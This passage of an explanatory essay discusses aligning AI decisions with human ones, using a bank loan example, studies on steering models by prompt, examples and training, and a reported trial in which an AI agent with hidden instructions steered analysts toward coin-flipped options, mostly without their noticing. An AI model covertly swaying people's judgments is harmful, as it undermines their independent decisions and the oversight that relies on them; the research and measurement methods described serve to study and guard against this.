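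It is unclear how useful the newer right to an explanation is in late 2026. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). For credit assessment and employment, those rules now start on December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right depends on a system being high-risk. An applicant refused a loan before December 2027 may therefore have a right that is formally in force but difficult to use.

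## Bringing model and human decisions closer

Suppose a bank's model agrees with its loan officers on 70% of loan applications, and the bank wants 85%. The bank can change the model so that its decisions match the officers' more often. But agreement may also rise without any change to the model, because officers who see the model's answers begin to copy them. The model is then no closer to what the officers would have decided on their own.

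### Telling the model how people decide

The easiest way to change a model's decisions is to describe the human norm in the prompt. The bank might write that its officers excuse missed payments caused by illness but refuse anyone with less than $200 a month to spare. The bank can revise this description in minutes because only the text changes. The model can't pick up a prejudice from the officers' records, because it isn't given them. But it will reproduce the prompt author's mistakes about how officers decide, and officers often can't say how they weigh one fact against another.

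A model may also ignore the description. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested this on 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever, which sends it down another track where it will kill one. A utilitarian pulls the lever because that saves more lives. On a strict deontological view, nobody may trade one life for others. The researchers gave each dilemma to GPT-3.5 100 times, to GPT-4 25 to 100 times and to o3-mini 25 times, and compared the answers with existing data from people.

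Without special instructions, the models were much more utilitarian than people. Engel and colleagues then told them to decide on utilitarian grounds, on deontological grounds, or by balancing the two. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer than GPT-4 but often refused to decide when the two principles clearly conflicted. GPT-4 remained utilitarian and essentially ignored the deontological instruction. o3-mini followed the deontological instruction but did not balance the two principles when told to. Results were also mixed when Weller and Barkett tried to give models a bank's weights and when Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule like a judge.

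All these models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But even a model that follows instructions well needs the right ones. Many people would pull a lever to divert a trolley but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. A strict utilitarian would do both and a strict deontologist would do neither, so each agrees with those people on only one of the two cases. For a model to match them on both, the prompt would have to explain where they draw the line, which philosophers still dispute.

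Engel and colleagues use human answers to detect a mismatch, but they don't aim to maximize agreement with people. They want a judge's AI tool to follow the norm the legislature has chosen, even if most people would decide differently. German constitutional law, for example, forbids the state to weigh lives against each other, and the Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane. A model that applied this norm perfectly could have a low agreement rate with the public and still do what Engel and colleagues want.

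### Showing the model past decisions

The bank can instead put some past files and decisions in the prompt and let the model work out the pattern. Examples can convey things that nobody has put into words. For instance, Feng and colleagues' models imitated a person's auction prices better after seeing some of that person's earlier ones.

But a small set of examples can also mislead the model. If all the approved applicants in the examples happen to own their homes, the model may treat home ownership as the reason for approval. The examples also have to be about applicants other than the one the model is judging, whereas the votes in the recidivism study's prompts were about the same defendant the model was judging.

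With thousands of files, the bank can train the model. For each file, the model gives a probability q that the officer approved. A common method adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is −ln q if the officer approved and −ln(1 − q) if the officer refused. On files like the one for the van, which 60% of officers approve, the average penalty is

−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.6. A well-trained model can therefore preserve the officers' disagreement in its probabilities, and the disagreement disappears only when the bank turns every probability above one half into a yes.

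Training carries the greatest risk of unwanted copying. The model can reduce its penalty by using any fact that helps to predict the officer's decisions, so it learns from a refusal based on prejudice as much as from a careful one. Deleting the applicant's neighbourhood from the files may not help, because the model might infer it from the employer or the bank branch. To leave out the decisions it wouldn't defend, the bank would first have to find them.

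### A description compared with a set of past cases

*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model given only a description with an older kind of program that learned from past cases. Each chose one of four insurance options for Alex, who avoids risk (risk tolerance 0), Brie, who is moderate (0.5), or Chad, who accepts risk (1).

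The older program used 5,000 training cases. For each option in a new case, it found similar past choices and estimated the risk tolerance of someone who would pick that option. If the estimates for the four options are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the program picks the option at 0.4 for Brie, because that is closest to Brie's risk tolerance of 0.5.

The researchers gave the language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, no past choices. For Brie, they prompted a model five times with a description of Brie and five times with descriptions of Alex or Chad. Each answer based on Brie's description counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each answer based on another description counted as a vote against the option it chose. The option with the highest total won.

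On 1,000 test cases for each of the three targets, the older program and GPT-4 both matched 89.2% of the correct choices, and GPT-5 matched 89.5%. With 3,000 choices per method, a difference this small could easily be chance.

The language models and the older program had different weaknesses, which the averages don't show. The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, so they must have matched Brie only about 70% of the time. The older program did better for Brie and was also nearly perfect for Alex, so it must have done worse than the language models for Chad. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude is hard to describe without words that also fit the extremes. The older program avoids this difficulty because its target can be any number between 0 and 1.

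The votes against an option may have made the results worse. Suppose three of the five answers for Brie choose plan B, which is correct, and two choose plan C. If Alex would also choose plan B, three answers for Alex count against it and cancel Brie's three votes, so plan C wins.

Alex, Brie and Chad are fictional. Mainali and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the risk tolerance that each option implied, and derived the correct choices from those estimates. The study shows that both methods can follow a given attitude to risk, but not that either can match a real person, whose choices are less consistent and depend on more than risk. The older program also learned from cases that included the same kind of estimates, which makes it more impressive that the language models did equally well without them.

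### Building in the steps people take

A model that decides in the same steps as a person might also match that person on unusual cases. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to build such models for choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier research had found that people simplify the facts before they compare patients. Some care only whether a patient has any dependants, not how many. Others just count the facts that favour each patient.

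The method models one person's choices between pairs of patients in two stages. It first learns an "editing rule" for each fact about the patients, which might drop the fact, rescale it or reduce it to a yes or no. A fixed rule then combines the edited facts into a probability of choosing each patient, for example the formula that predicts chess results from the difference between two players' ratings.

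Suppose someone gives one point to a patient with any dependants and none to a patient without. An ordinary weighted sum might give half a point for each dependant instead. If the patients are otherwise identical, the two models predict the following chances of choosing the patient with more dependants:

| | Any dependants = 1 point | Each dependant = ½ point |
|---|---|---|
| Three dependants against one | 50% | 73% |
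| One dependant against none | 73% | 62% |

The weighted sum predicts a clear preference between the first two patients, though this person has none. Editing rules can also depend on other facts. For example, a bank that coded notes about illness could learn that an officer treats missed payments as zero whenever there is such a note.

Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from a few axioms, which describe partly how people choose and partly how they should. One is that the order of the two patients must not affect the choice, so by design the model won't copy a person's tendency to pick whoever comes first. No axiom excludes prejudice, but if an officer takes points off for a certain neighbourhood, the bank can see this in the editing rule and remove it. That is much harder with a language model trained on the same decisions.

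These models predicted people's kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier kinds of model did. As with fitted weights, accurate prediction doesn't prove that people think in the same steps as the model. A better test for the person in the table would be to change a patient's number of dependants from one to three and see whether the person's choice stays the same.

### Experts who follow the model

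People's decisions can also move closer to a model's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) reports a randomized trial of this effect. Fifty professional analysts advised an invented farming cooperative on whether to extend a subsidised advice service to all farms or end it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. The analysts used Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on request, with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

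Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- *Outcome*: crop yield per hectare, or yield per amount spent on running the farm.
- *Method*: compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after adjusting for differences between them.
- *Farms*: only those that had enrolled in the service, or all members.
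- *Weighting*: count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

Experts could defend either option in each case, and each choice could move the result by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

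In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper on the trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the separate rates as 92% for the outcome, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method and 81% for the choice of farms.

A coin flip agrees with anyone's independent choice half the time on average, so the other 36 points are a measure of the agent's influence. If analysts choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent opposes it, the effect of the agent's position is

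86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is 60 to 83 points. Assuming no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72 of every 100 choices would have changed if the coin had landed the other way.

In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. These rates come from few cases, but the difference is too large to be chance. According to 新智元, one analyst read the material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's suggestions on two of the decisions where it argued for a different option.

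KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its opinion first on 77% of the decisions, so it usually didn't have to overcome a view the analysts had already stated. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed an extension. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then, the recommendation depended largely on whether the estimate had passed the board's threshold. The four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.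 Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier steps.

### What the analysts knew about the influence

More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This need not be dishonest. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it. But the coin flips show that many of them would have accepted an argument for the opposite option.

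Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

The trial probably shows more influence than a loan officer would experience. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. All of them worked on the same task with invented data. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. In Dane County, where a judge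 saw a formula's recommendation without an agent arguing for it, agreement rose by less than six points.

Even an agent without hidden instructions is not neutral. In a separate check, such an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts used it, they might agree because they had all followed its choices, and a bank could mistake this for a consensus among experts.

Keeping experts from using the agent could also lead to more serious errors and slower work. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because the 11 chose their own group, the agent may not account for the whole difference, but a bank might reasonably want its officers to use such a tool.

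### Keeping the human decisions separate

Agreement that a bank records after its officers have seen the model's answer doesn't show that the model matches their independent judgement. Let A be the share of files on which the officers and the model would agree independently. Let s be the chance that an officer who disagrees switches to the model's answer, and t the chance that an officer who agrees switches away from it. Then

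recorded agreement = A × (1 − t) + (1 − A) × s

With the rates from the 38 cases in the trial, s = 0.60 and t = 0.06, recorded agreement is 0.60 + 0.34 × A:

| Independent agreement | Recorded agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 100% | 94% |

Bank officers may switch less often than these analysts did. But if they switched at the same rates, even a model that always gave the opposite answer to theirs would appear to agree with them on 60% of files, and a 30-point difference between two models would shrink to 10 points.

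The bank could measure A directly by hiding the model's answer on a random share of files, as the researchers did in Dane County. With 600 hidden files and an agreement rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points. The difference in agreement between the hidden and visible files also shows how much the model influences the officers.

Alternatively, every officer could record a decision, see the model's answer and then record a final decision. This reveals s and t as well as A. But officers who know the answer is coming may take less care over their first decision, and once they have committed to it, they may be less willing to switch than in ordinary work.

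KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they ask an agent. This records their independent view, but it may not stop the agent from swaying their final decision, since the analysts in the trial often dropped views they had already stated. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggested having agents present the best arguments for both sides or ask for the person's view first. The trial did not test whether either would reduce the agent's influence.

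The bank could measure influence more precisely by copying the trial and showing officers answers chosen by coin flip. It should use only invented files, because a random answer could lead an officer to refuse a real applicant a loan.

Hiding the model's answer may not be enough once officers have used the model for a year, because they may have learned its usual answers. The bank should therefore collect some decisions before it introduces the model, or keep a few officers who never see its answers. It also has to withhold the officers' decisions on the test files from the model. Each record should show whether the officer saw the model's answer before deciding, in case the bank later trains a new model on its records.
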